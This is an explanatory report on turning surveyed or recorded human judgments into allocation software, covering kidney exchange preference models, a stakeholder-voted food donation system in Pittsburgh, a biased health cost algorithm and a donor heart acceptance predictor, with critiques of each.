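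To turn the choices into numbers, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. It gives each profile *i* a score *w*ᵢ, and the probability that a respondent prefers profile *i* to profile *j* is

P(*i* over *j*) = *w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ)

The researchers fitted the eight scores to the recorded choices and set the highest to 1, since only the ratios between scores matter.

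| Patient | Comparisons won | Score | Simulated chance of a match, compared with no priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 94% | 1.000 | higher |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer | 77% | 0.236 | higher |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 | higher |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 56% | 0.070 | lower |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer | 44% | 0.036 | lower |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer | 36% | 0.024 | lower |
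| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 | lower |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer | 6% | 0.003 | lower |

For example, the model predicts a probability of 0.236 / (0.236 + 0.103), or about 70%, that a 30-year-old who rarely drank but has had cancer will be chosen over a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily. This model is equivalent to the logit model from the start of the report, with *d* equal to the difference between the logarithms of the two scores.

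The first patient's score is more than four times the second's, which means that about four out of five choices between them would go to the first. It doesn't mean that respondents thought saving the first was four times as important. If every respondent slightly preferred the first patient, all the choices would go the same way and the ratio would grow without limit. The scores therefore measure how widely people agree on an order, and are weak evidence of how strongly they feel.

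### Using the scores to choose between matchings

Freedman and colleagues let the scores break ties but never reduce the number of transplants, because no respondent had said whether, for example, one young patient should come before two old ones. The software first finds the largest possible number of transplants, *Q*, without using the profiles. It then looks for the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that include at least *Q* patients. In the earlier example, if one type B patient is 30 with cancer in remission and the other is 70 and otherwise healthy, and neither drank much, the software picks the 30-year-old, whose score is 0.236 against the 70-year-old's 0.070.

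The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, with a pool of patients designed to resemble the American exchange. Half of the proposed matches fell through, as many do in practice. About 62% of patients got a match with or without the scores, and without them this rate was about the same for every profile. Although the scores were used only to break ties, the most popular profile got a match nearly twice as often as the least popular when they were applied. The three highest-scoring profiles were matched more often than without the scores, and the three lowest less often. In a later simulation with the same scores, the two in the middle were also matched less often.

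Most of that difference was among pairs who are hard to match because the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both. A type O patient can accept only a type O kidney, and only a type AB patient can accept a type AB kidney. Other pairs were matched at similarly high rates under both versions. So old patients with type O lost much more than old patients with easier-to-match blood types, although nobody in the survey had considered blood type.

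The order of the scores mattered much more than their exact values. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, the matches hardly changed. Counting how often each profile won would have given the same order without any model.

The exact scores could still matter when the choice is between groups of patients. Suppose the software can match either one patient with the most popular profile and one with the least popular, or two patients with the second most popular profile. The original scores favour the first option, with a total of 1.003 against 0.472, while the evenly spaced scores favour the second, 1.998 to 1.993. The survey can't show which is right, because respondents only compared one patient with another. The simulation suggests that such cases have little effect on the overall results.

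Freedman and colleagues present this work as a proof of concept and advise against using their scores in a real exchange. A real policy would need more than two ages. Respondents would also need expert advice, for instance on the prognosis of someone with skin cancer in remission, which most presumably had to guess.

### Respondents who disagree with one another

A single set of scores turns a majority preference into a fixed rule. For the two type B patients above, the model predicts that people would choose the 30-year-old with cancer over the healthy 70-year-old 77% of the time, but the software always picks the 30-year-old.

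Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, used the same survey answers to build a version that keeps the disagreement among respondents. She assumed each person has their own weights on age, drinking and cancer, and estimated the weights' average and how they vary across people. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the software draws one set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to score every patient who could receive that donor's kidney. The weights reflect the surveyed population's views, not the donor's. The software still chooses only among the largest possible sets of swaps.

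Freedman compared the versions by ranking each recipient's profile from 1 (the favourite) to 8 (the last choice), using the weights drawn for that donation. Over 50 simulated runs, the median average rank was 3.24 with the random draws, 3.66 with a single set of scores and 4.06 with no priorities. All three versions matched about 62% of patients. The gaps between profiles were smaller with the random draws than with a single set of scores, because an unpopular profile sometimes benefited from an unusual draw.

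The improvement in rank is weak evidence that people would like the results better. The random draws determined whom the new version favoured and were also the standard for judging all three versions, so the new version had a built-in advantage. Nobody asked the respondents which version they preferred.

The narrower gaps are a better argument for the method, at least for anyone who supports the weighted lotteries discussed earlier, because patients whom most people would rank lower keep a chance. But the method gives every view some influence, including views that come from prejudice or careless answers. Another way to handle disagreement is to build a model of each person's preferences and count each model's output as a vote, as a food charity in Pittsburgh did.

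### People who would rather flip a coin

All these models treat each answer as a real preference for one patient. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption by giving two groups 15 questions about who should get a kidney. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient, while the other 62 people could also choose to let a coin flip decide. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers (30%).

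In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient in each pair got 83% of the votes. In the second group, which could also ask for a coin flip, that patient got 89% if the coin answers are left out. If people only wanted a coin flip when they saw no difference between the patients, each coin answer should count as half a vote for each patient, which brings the second group's figure to 77%. Both figures differ from 83% by a statistically significant amount. Assuming that the two groups were otherwise alike, about 70% of the coin answers would have become votes for the more popular patient if the coin hadn't been available. Many people who wanted a coin flip therefore seem to have leaned towards one patient, but not enough to want that preference to decide who got the kidney.

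McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical, except that A has three drinks a week and B has four. People overwhelmingly gave the kidney to A when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when they were allowed to. A model fitted to the forced choices would score A much higher than B because of one drink a week, and tie-breaking software using those scores would give A the kidney every time.

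A larger experiment tested why people choose to flip a coin instead of picking a patient. Two groups of 132 people each answered 40 questions. The possible explanations included that the patients seem too similar, that both seem very deserving, and that each is better in some respect. No single explanation fitted everyone. Among the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the model based on similarity fitted best for 27% and the model based on both patients being very deserving for 21%. The standard logit model fitted best for only 5%. These percentages are rough because each person's model was fitted to 20 answers, but they suggest that a designer can't treat every coin flip as a tie.

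### The same question on another day

A survey that asks each question once can't show whether people would give the same answer next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their attributes so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeated questions.

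In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants, almost everyone answered the three easy questions consistently. On the three hard ones, participants gave an answer other than their usual one 12% to 14% of the time, compared with a little less than half the time for someone answering at random. Individuals ranged from splitting their answers evenly on a hard question to never changing them, and only five of the 52 never changed their answer to any of the six questions.

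People don't seem to have changed their answers out of haste, because they took longer when they departed from their usual choice (for one question, an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1). They changed more often when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients about equally. This complicates fitting a model, because the close calls that are most informative about a person's weights are also the least reliable.

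Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on about 73%. For an imaginary respondent who followed one fixed rule perfectly, the models agreed on 89%, so the limits of the data explain only some of the disagreement. The gap between 80% and 73% probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and should have been less erratic with more data.

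Changes of this kind are a bigger problem for a system that follows one doctor's or patient's views than for one that follows a public ranking. If people waver at random, most of the changes cancel out in an average over hundreds of respondents. Averaging helps less when the public is almost evenly divided. In one of the hard questions, the first patient was underweight, had one elderly dependent and would gain ten years of life, while the second was obese, had none and would gain 20 years. Respondents chose the first patient 53% of the time, a lead small enough that another round of the survey could reverse it.

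*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with many more people, found similar instability. It analysed 404 participants who had completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check. On average, they changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and more often when the patients' advantages were evenly matched. The models fitted to a person's sessions also became less similar over time. For the least stable participants, the models made 5% to 16% more prediction errors than for the most stable ones, and their errors grew over time.

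When someone changes their mind, it seems better for a system to follow the later answer if the change came from reflection, but the earlier one if it came from tiredness. Some participants used fewer of the patients' attributes as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered or lost interest, and their choices alone don't show which. Researchers have since begun to look for the same disagreement and indecision in language models, as in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026).

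### Rules that a weighted sum misses

Freedman's later model, like many similar models, assumes that preferences are additive, with each attribute having a fixed weight regardless of the patient's other attributes. The eight scores allow a rough check of this assumption because the researchers estimated them separately, without assuming additivity. If the attributes added up in the logit model, the penalties would multiply in the scores. A 30-year-old with both cancer and heavy drinking would then score 0.236 × 0.103 = 0.024. The actual score is 0.036, about 50% higher, and the other patients with more than one disadvantage show a similar gap. A disadvantage therefore lowered a patient's score by a somewhat smaller proportion when the patient already had another. The order of the eight profiles is the same either way, so the additive assumption made little difference for this survey.

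The assumption looks worse when attributes can take many values and people explain how they decide. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney and had each of them talk through three pairs of patients. Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise counted an attribute unevenly. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others ignored waiting time until it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. A person with that threshold treats waits of one and four years as the same, but waits of four and six years as very different. A fixed weight per year would give the first gap more weight, because it is three years long and the second is only two.

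Participants also let one attribute change the importance of another. Two thought a patient's children should count only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough that they probably were. Several compared attributes in order of importance. One looked first at the years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependents only if the patients would gain a similar number of years.

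That last rule sounds reasonable, but no set of scores can reproduce it. Suppose that "close" means within five years, and consider three invented patients:

| | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

A and B are close in age, so the respondent chooses B, who has more dependents. B and C are also close, so she chooses C for the same reason. But A and C are eight years apart, so she chooses A over C. A Bradley-Terry model cannot fit this cycle, because B's score would have to be higher than A's, C's higher than B's and A's higher than C's. A designer could argue that the respondent is inconsistent and that a policy shouldn't reproduce the cycle. That may be right, but the designer is then using the model to correct her choices as well as to learn from them.

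Four of the 20 participants also changed their minds during the interviews about whether an attribute mattered, two of them about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. A third participant had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't count, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some said that more information might change them. Yet many participants thought that adding up weights best described their method, even without being able to say what the weights were. A study of 20 people can't show how common each rule is, and people's explanations may not match what drove their choices.

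Some of these rules can be built into a model. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani et al., 2025) splits the decision into two steps. The model first learns how a person edits each attribute, for example by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some". This editing can depend on the patient's other attributes. The model then combines the edited values, for instance with the Bradley-Terry formula. On kidney choices, these models predicted people's answers at least as well as earlier models and were easier to interpret. But when the second step uses Bradley-Terry, each patient still gets a single score, so the model can't reproduce circular choices like those above.

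### Should the public's views on drinking count?

Better models would also capture judgments that many people think a hospital shouldn't act on. Drinking is the clearest example in Freedman and colleagues' survey. By their scores, about 91% of choices between two healthy 30-year-olds would favor the one who rarely drank.

The survey doesn't record why participants chose as they did. In the interviews, some participants took past habits as a sign of whether a patient would look after the new kidney. Others thought patients who had ignored warnings should be held responsible. A third group wanted to ignore the patient's past, or to ask only whether the patient had been treated for addiction.

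People may give drinkers lower priority because they expect the transplant to work less well or because they blame them for drinking. A choice between two profiles looks the same in either case, so the fitted score mixes a medical prediction with a moral judgment. Doctors can make the prediction from medical data instead of relying on laypeople's guesses, and if the system already counted expected survival, counting drinking as well would penalise drinkers twice. More data won't settle the question of blame, and Bunnik's objection to blaming liver patients for addiction applies here too.

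Defenders of the method can reply that researchers can screen the attributes before the survey. Freedman and colleagues kept only those that more people supported than opposed, and left out race, which most respondents did not consider acceptable. For a real exchange, they would have experts help choose the attributes. Their own screening was fairly weak because respondents had to come up with attributes themselves. The five people who objected to behavioural health were those who happened to think of it, and others might have objected if asked directly.

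The scores suggest that an exchange could screen out criteria even after the survey. The order is the same among patients who rarely drank and among heavy drinkers: young and healthy, young with cancer, old and healthy, then old with cancer. An exchange that rejected drinking as a criterion could therefore drop it and keep the public's ranking on age and health without interviewing anyone again. However, Freedman and colleagues warn that subtler forms of bias could remain.

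It is less clear who should do the screening. Doctors can say whether past drinking shortens the life of a transplanted kidney, but they have no special authority on whether patients should be held responsible for it. Freedman and colleagues similarly doubt that medical training helps much with the question of dependents. They also suggest finding ways for experts to correct the results, which would give experts the final say on the public's values unless the policy limited them to correcting errors of fact.

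Keswani and colleagues propose citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of people discuss a policy until they agree. Members could first hear the medical evidence on drinking and would have to give reasons, so any argument based on blame would be made openly. They wouldn't need to agree on precise weights, because in the simulations the order of the patients accounted for nearly all of the effect.

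## Food donations in Pittsburgh: a model for each stakeholder and a vote

The kidney researchers first fitted one set of scores to everybody's answers. In Pittsburgh, another team built a separate model of each person's priorities and had the models vote on where to send each donation of surplus food. Shops and caterers with food about to expire call a charity, 412 Food Rescue, whose dispatchers choose a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter. A volunteer then drives the food there.

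*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) explains that the charity wanted software because each dispatcher handled over 100 donations on a busy day, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation saves driving but can leave poorer neighbourhoods with less. The staff didn't know how to balance the two. Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 participants: six donors, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one), eight people from recipient organisations, and the three employees who oversaw the matching.

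### Two ways to build a personal model

The researchers took the factors from earlier interviews with stakeholders. There were eight:

- travel time from donor to recipient
- number of clients the organisation serves
- access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood
- median household income there
- poverty rate there
- weeks since the organisation's last donation
- donations it received in the past three months
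- type of food, common (bread, produce) or uncommon (meat, dairy, prepared meals)

They left out the organisation's type and address, which might hint at its clients' race, age or gender.

Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions, each a choice between two invented recipients, and 13 later answered another 50 to 100. Lee and colleagues fitted a discrete choice model to each person's answers, much like the Bradley-Terry model used for kidneys but with normally distributed errors. They treat the answers as social preferences, meaning views about what would do most good for society. But unlike most people in the kidney surveys, some of these participants stood to gain from their answers. For example, a pantry in a poor neighbourhood gets more food if the system gives poverty more weight. The researchers think manipulation is unlikely because each model affects many unpredictable decisions,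 though they haven't tested this.

Fifteen participants also each wrote their own rule, giving points for each factor. They then answered 50 new questions, saw their rule and the model learned from their choices as unlabelled graphs, and picked the one that represented them better. Ten picked the learned model and five picked their own rule. Among the 14 participants with complete data, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of the new answers and the handwritten rules 78%. One man kept his rule even though it predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%, because he thought policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

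The two methods could also bring out different priorities in the same person. One employee wrote a rule that favoured poor neighbourhoods, but when she compared pairs, she was reminded of real deliveries and gave more weight to travel time. She chose the model learned from her comparisons because she thought it was closer to what mattered in practice. A designer who used only one method would have recorded either her ideals or her working habits and missed the other.

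### Counting the votes

For each donation, every model ranks all the available recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. With *m* recipients, the recipient a model ranks first gets *m* − 1 points, the second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to 0. The recipient with the most total points comes first in the combined ranking.

In this invented example, a volunteer, a donor and a dispatcher rank three organisations, and then two more open for the day.

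| | Three recipients | Five recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's ranking | A, C, B | A, C, B, D, E |
| Donor's ranking | A, B, C | A, B, C, D, E |
| Dispatcher's ranking | B, C, A | B, D, E, C, A |
| Borda scores | A 4, B 3, C 2 | B 9, A 8, C 6, D 5, E 2 |

With three recipients, A wins with 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points. With five, A has 4 + 4 + 0 = 8, but B wins with 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. No voter has changed the order of A and B, and two of the three still prefer A. D and E get the fewest points overall, but the dispatcher ranks both of them between B and A, which increases B's lead on that ballot from two points to four. If D and E close again, A gets the food. This could easily happen in Pittsburgh, because opening hours and the type of food determine which organisations are available.

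Other voting rules have flaws too. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings, of three or more options, into one group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If every voter prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.
- No single voter always gets their way.

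The Borda count breaks the condition about A and B, as the example shows. Arrow's theorem doesn't imply that group decisions are arbitrary or that a rule goes wrong every time. With only two options, majority voting meets all the conditions. The theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone. The Pittsburgh models contain numerical weights, and a designer could average these into one formula that orders A and B the same way regardless of who else is open. But averaging assumes that a given weight means as much to a volunteer as to a dispatcher, which brings back the problem of comparing different people's scales.

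The team chose the Borda count partly because it is simple and partly because the models make mistakes. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) proved that if the Borda count puts option A far enough ahead of option B under people's true rankings, the chance that the predicted rankings reverse them shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also constructed a case with clear margins in which any rule that follows pairwise majorities would probably get a pair wrong. The proof assumes random errors. Several participants preferred medium-sized organisations, which a single weight on size can't express, so their models would make the same mistake every time, and such errors don't necessarily cancel out.

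### Three employees with 46% of the vote

All but one participant thought a group's influence should depend on its role. The researchers averaged the participants' proposals and split each group's share equally among its members.

| Group | Share of the vote | Members | Share per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2% |
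| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8% |

One employee therefore counts for about as much as five recipient organisations. With equal votes, the staff together would have had 13% of the vote. Participants justified the difference by saying that the staff knew the whole operation, while donors had no part in it after handing over the food. Nearly everyone, including the donors, ranked donors last or joint last.

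These shares are the participants' judgements, and a different group might have set different ones. Lee and colleagues report results only for these shares, so it isn't clear how much the choice of shares matters. The people who eat the food had no vote. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them because, the researchers explain, clients usually know little about how the food reaches them and the charity had no contact details for them. All but one of the participants were white.

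### The models and the dispatchers' record

The researchers ran the combined model on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated between March and August 2018. For each donation, the model chose among organisations that accepted that type of food and were open for at least two hours before 6 p.m.

| | Dispatchers | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
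| Share going to the least-served half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The model spread the food more evenly, sent more of it to poorer areas and shortened the typical trip. Its Gini index was closer to that of a random choice among eligible organisations (32) than to the dispatchers'. The shift towards poorer areas was smaller, about three percentage points at the median.

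The model did better than the dispatchers on both need and distance. If the dispatchers had been trading one against the other, a model that did better on need should have done worse on distance, so their record is poor evidence of how they valued either. When asked, the staff put most weight on travel time and on how long an organisation had gone without a donation. In practice, some organisations got dozens of donations and many got hardly any. Lee and colleagues say this is partly because dispatchers tend to think of organisations they have used recently. A discrete choice model fitted to the record could have learned this habit as though it were a preference.

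Part of the gap may come from practical obstacles that the simulation ignored. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, a post from the platform the charity uses for dispatching, a donation on a busy day might go to the first organisation that answers the phone. In the simulation, recipients always answered and accepted the food, and volunteers accepted every trip. The distance figures in particular may therefore make the model look better than it would be in practice.

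Spreading donations evenly across organisations also leaves them uneven across people. In the study, one after-school programme served 20 clients a month and one food pantry served 500. Giving both the same number of donations would lower the Gini index, but each of the programme's clients would get 25 times as much food as each of the pantry's.

### What participants said

All the participants said that the charity's openness to different groups made it and its algorithm seem fairer. Five liked that the Borda count gives every organisation a score, and four called it democratic, although the researchers had avoided that word. Three found it hard to think of an alternative. Almost everyone wanted a dispatcher to make the final decision, so the software shows the top 12 organisations with their scores and how each stakeholder group ranked them.

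Seeing the models changed some people's views of themselves and others. One volunteer realised that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't matter. Employees discovered that they disagreed about size and how much weight to give poverty. They had also assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but some volunteers gave the recipients' needs equal weight.

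Openness lowered one volunteer's trust in the charity. The volunteer, a woman in her twenties, saw that the staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, the factors she cared about most. She still considered the algorithm fair because people had built it together.

The interviews are weak evidence that the method itself produces trust. The participants were volunteers paid $10 an hour, and there was no comparison group. One donor said he found the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers during the study, a reason that wouldn't apply to the hundreds of organisations that didn't take part.

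A broader objection is that people can only vote on the choices they are given. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a critique based on how school systems assign students, argues that collecting individual preferences may hinder distributive justice, and calls for more expressive forms of participation. In Pittsburgh, stakeholders helped choose the factors, but they could not use the pairwise questions to ask the charity to recruit more drivers for distant neighbourhoods.

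### When voters disagree more

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, reanalysed 19 of the Pittsburgh models, giving each an equal vote. They treat a person's weights as a direction in space, so that two people with the same priorities are 0 degrees apart and two with opposite priorities are 180 degrees apart. If recipients are spread evenly in every direction, two people agree on this share of pairs:

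1 − angle/180

The average angle was 62 degrees, which means agreement on about 66% of pairs.

They then tested the Borda count and four other rules for proportionality, which requires the group's ranking to match each voter's own ranking on at least that voter's share of the pairs. With 19 equal voters, that share is only 1/19, or about 5%. All five rules passed easily and gave nearly the same results. But the test is very lenient, since deciding each pair by coin flip would match every voter about half the time. By the paper's figures, the worst-served participant agreed with the group's ranking on about 58% of pairs, which is not much better than chance.

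The choice of rule mattered more when Baharav and colleagues kept only the two factors that divided participants most. The worst-served person then agreed with the Borda ranking on about 9% of pairs, compared with about 30% under a proportional version of the Borda count. That version puts the Borda winner first, reduces the weight of its supporters' votes, and repeats this for each later place. For a single donation, it picks the same recipient as the ordinary Borda count. It would help a minority in Pittsburgh only if the reduced weights carried over to the next donation, or if dispatchers often chose from further down the list.

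Other recent work applies similar ideas to budgets and AI systems. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), citizens set some parameters of a voting rule before it divides a budget, and afterwards each gets a receipt showing how the rule spent their virtual share. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a Borda vote as one way to govern AI systems built from many contributors' models, but doesn't implement it.

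### What the charity uses now

In 2019 the researchers planned to deploy the voting system and study its long-term effects. One of them still presents the test on historical data in a lecture, *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026). The charity's dispatchers now use a tool called Suggested Nonprofits, which Food Rescue Hero developed after research with Lee and a colleague. It removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, and ranks the rest higher if they are close to the donor or haven't received food for a while. Food Rescue Hero doesn't mention a vote or stakeholder models in its description of the tool.

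The charity's staff gave those two ranking factors the most weight in 2019. The current ranking includes neither food access nor poverty, the factors the volunteer worried about. Food Rescue Hero says it wants to add data on food insecurity, but that the data are patchy across the areas it serves. Since May 2025, the charity has also used a language model tool, described by Raman, Tang and colleagues in *RescueLens*, to sort volunteers' feedback, though not to allocate donations.

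In *People Over Algorithms*, written for Food Rescue Hero, Ridge reports that deliveries to organisations in the least-served quarter have doubled since Suggested Nonprofits launched. This is encouraging, but the figure comes from the platform itself and has no comparison group. Organisations selected because they had received very few deliveries would probably have received more later even without the tool.

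## Past decisions as evidence of values: hospital spending, donor hearts and cash transfers

Software that learns from past decisions can pick up habits like those of the Pittsburgh dispatchers. American health systems have used such software to rank patients by their likely cost, and organ teams can use it to forecast which donor hearts surgeons will accept. Economists have also inferred the values that would justify a Mexican welfare programme. Records like these don't include the reasons for each decision.

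### Ranking patients by predicted cost

American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs, and many choose those patients with commercial software that gives each patient a risk score. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. According to *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health*, the algorithm influences the care of over 70 million people.

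The score forecast health care costs, which are an imperfect proxy for need. Sicker people usually cost more, but spending also depends on access to care, as *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* points out. A patient generates a bill only if she can get to a clinic, a doctor orders the treatment and somebody pays for it. Her spending record shows what the health system provided, which may be much less than she needed.

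Three invented patients show the effect:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care the illness calls for, per year | $20,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Share of that care the patient gets | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Spending per year | $18,000 | $12,000 | $13,500 |

Ranked by spending, the order is A, C, B, even though B is as ill as A and more ill than C. To tie with C, B would need an illness that called for $22,500 of care, 1.5 times as much as C's. If one group gets 60% of the care it needs and another gets 90%, members of the first group must be 1.5 times as sick to reach the same score.

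The forecasts in this example are perfect, so a more accurate cost model wouldn't help B. Removing race from the inputs wouldn't help either, because the model would still predict spending, which understates B's illness. No one had to decide that B matters less than C, but an analyst who treated spending as an observed preference would conclude that the health system gives B's health a low weight.

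*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. For a fixed number of places, this means the cost proxy reduced the number of Black patients chosen by about 62%. The 46.5% figure assumes that the gap in illness is eliminated, so it is a benchmark for replacement models that none of them may reach.

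A replacement target can have a milder form of the same fault. Software that predicts the number of diagnoses on file can underestimate how ill a patient is if they rarely see a doctor, because they will have fewer diagnoses. Blood tests are better evidence, but only for people who get tested. Even a model that measured illness perfectly would rank patients by need, although the extra help might do more for someone less ill.

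Obermeyer's team later developed a corrected algorithm, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes as much fairer and more accurate. The same paper notes that the original finding concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. Checking elsewhere is still difficult. In 2024, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reported that researchers had no agreed quantitative method for routinely testing models in use for bias. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, add that most researchers have adjusted the models and few have seriously tried to fix the data. They propose a metric based on learning curves, which show how a model's performance changes as it trains on more examples.

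### Forecasting which hearts surgeons will accept

Most potential donor hearts in the United States are never transplanted, although hundreds of people die each year waiting for one. Wayda, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of donor heart acceptance for transplant and its clinical implications*, built ToP-HAT, a web tool that predicts whether a heart will be accepted for transplant. They intend it mainly for organ procurement organisations, which assess donors and offer their organs to transplant centres. A full cardiac examination is expensive, and the delay can harm the donor's other organs. If a heart is very unlikely to be accepted, the team may do better to skip the examination.

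The researchers had detailed records of 4,130 potential donors from 2015 to 2020. They trained several models on half of the records and tested them on the other half. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. When given one accepted heart and one refused heart at random, it assigns the accepted heart a higher chance of acceptance 90% of the time. ToP-HAT uses this model with 18 facts about the donor.

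To predict well, the tool has to reproduce surgeons' habits, including some that its developers criticise. Centres accepted 78% of hearts from donors under 35 and 26% of those from donors aged 50 or over. After adjustment for other risk factors, a donor age over 50 cut the odds of acceptance to about a tenth. That would reduce an 80% chance of acceptance (odds of 4 to 1) to a 29% chance (odds of 0.4 to 1).

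Wayda and colleagues call this penalty for older donors excessive. Some centres report excellent results with carefully chosen older donors, and donors over 50 provide about 20% of the hearts transplanted in Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs, compared with only about 10% of accepted hearts in the American data. They also question the penalties for mild thickening of the heart muscle and for weak pumping, which is usually reversible. Diabetes and high blood pressure count against a donor even when scans of the heart are normal.

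A low score can also help cause the refusal it predicts. Centres accepted 72% of hearts whose coronary arteries looked normal on an angiogram, but only 12% of hearts from high-risk donors who hadn't had the scan. Part of this gap exists because teams skip the scan when a heart already looks hopeless. But if a team skips it because of a low score, surgeons have less reason to accept the heart, and their refusal then seems to confirm the score. If developers retrained the tool on later records, the training data would include refusals the tool had helped cause.

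These habits also change over time. In nationwide data on 73,948 potential donors from 2005 to 2020, cocaine use and hepatitis C gradually came to have less influence on acceptance, and donor age came to have more. Wayda and colleagues warn that ToP-HAT doesn't capture such variation and that users should interpret its predictions in their local context.

Nobody can observe how a discarded heart would have performed, but one centre sometimes transplants a heart that another has declined. In *Donor heart selection*, Khasati, Machaal and colleagues (2007) followed 93 such hearts in Britain, all declined on medical grounds. They found no significant difference in deaths within 30 days between the recipients of these hearts and the recipients of 723 hearts that no centre had declined. This suggests that one centre's refusal is weak evidence of a bad heart. It doesn't show that refused hearts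 in general are safe, because the comparison is small and the second centre had judged each heart good enough to use.

Wayda and colleagues also suggest that a centre could use ToP-HAT to check whether it turns down hearts that others would take. This could make an unusually cautious centre behave more like the average one. But ToP-HAT can't show that the average centre is too cautious about donors over 50, because the average is the standard it uses.

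### Doctors' treatments as a measure of urgency

The American system for ranking heart patients also relies on doctors' decisions. Since 18 October 2018 it has sorted adults into six statuses. According to *Evaluation of the OPTN Six-Status Heart Allocation System*, these are meant to put patients at the highest risk of death first. The statuses depend largely on treatment, so patients whose doctors have put them on more intensive support generally rank higher, on the reasonable assumption that doctors keep such support for the sickest.

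The assumption weakens once treatment affects a patient's place in the queue, because a doctor then has a reason to use a device earlier than she otherwise would. Suppose 100 patients have a pump because they need it, and 20% of them would die within six weeks without a transplant. Doctors then give the same pump to 100 healthier patients, of whom 5% would die. The average risk among pump patients falls to 12.5%, but all 200 have the same status. If another patient is as ill as the first 100 but her doctor doesn't use the pump, she ranks below the healthier 100, who are in less danger.

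Zhang, Narang and Jasseron (2024), in *Development and validation of a risk score predicting death without transplant*, call the system susceptible to manipulation. In a passage quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, they say doctors can manipulate it through overtreatment or by requesting exceptions, which give patients a higher status than the standard criteria allow. One result fits the pump example. When the researchers counted balloon pumps and pumps inserted through the skin as short-term support, its estimated effect on the risk of death fell by 54%. This drop would make sense if many patients with these devices were in less danger. It doesn't prove that doctors were gaming the rules, since lighter devices suit less ill patients and a pump that works lowers the risk.

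A study from March 2026 gives more direct evidence about exceptions, though it concerns children. The study, reported by Stanford Medicine, found that children who moved up the heart list by exception were less sick than children who met the standard criteria for the same category. Some doctors who sought exceptions may have known something about their patients that the criteria missed, but the exceptions still moved less urgent patients ahead on a list meant to rank patients by urgency.

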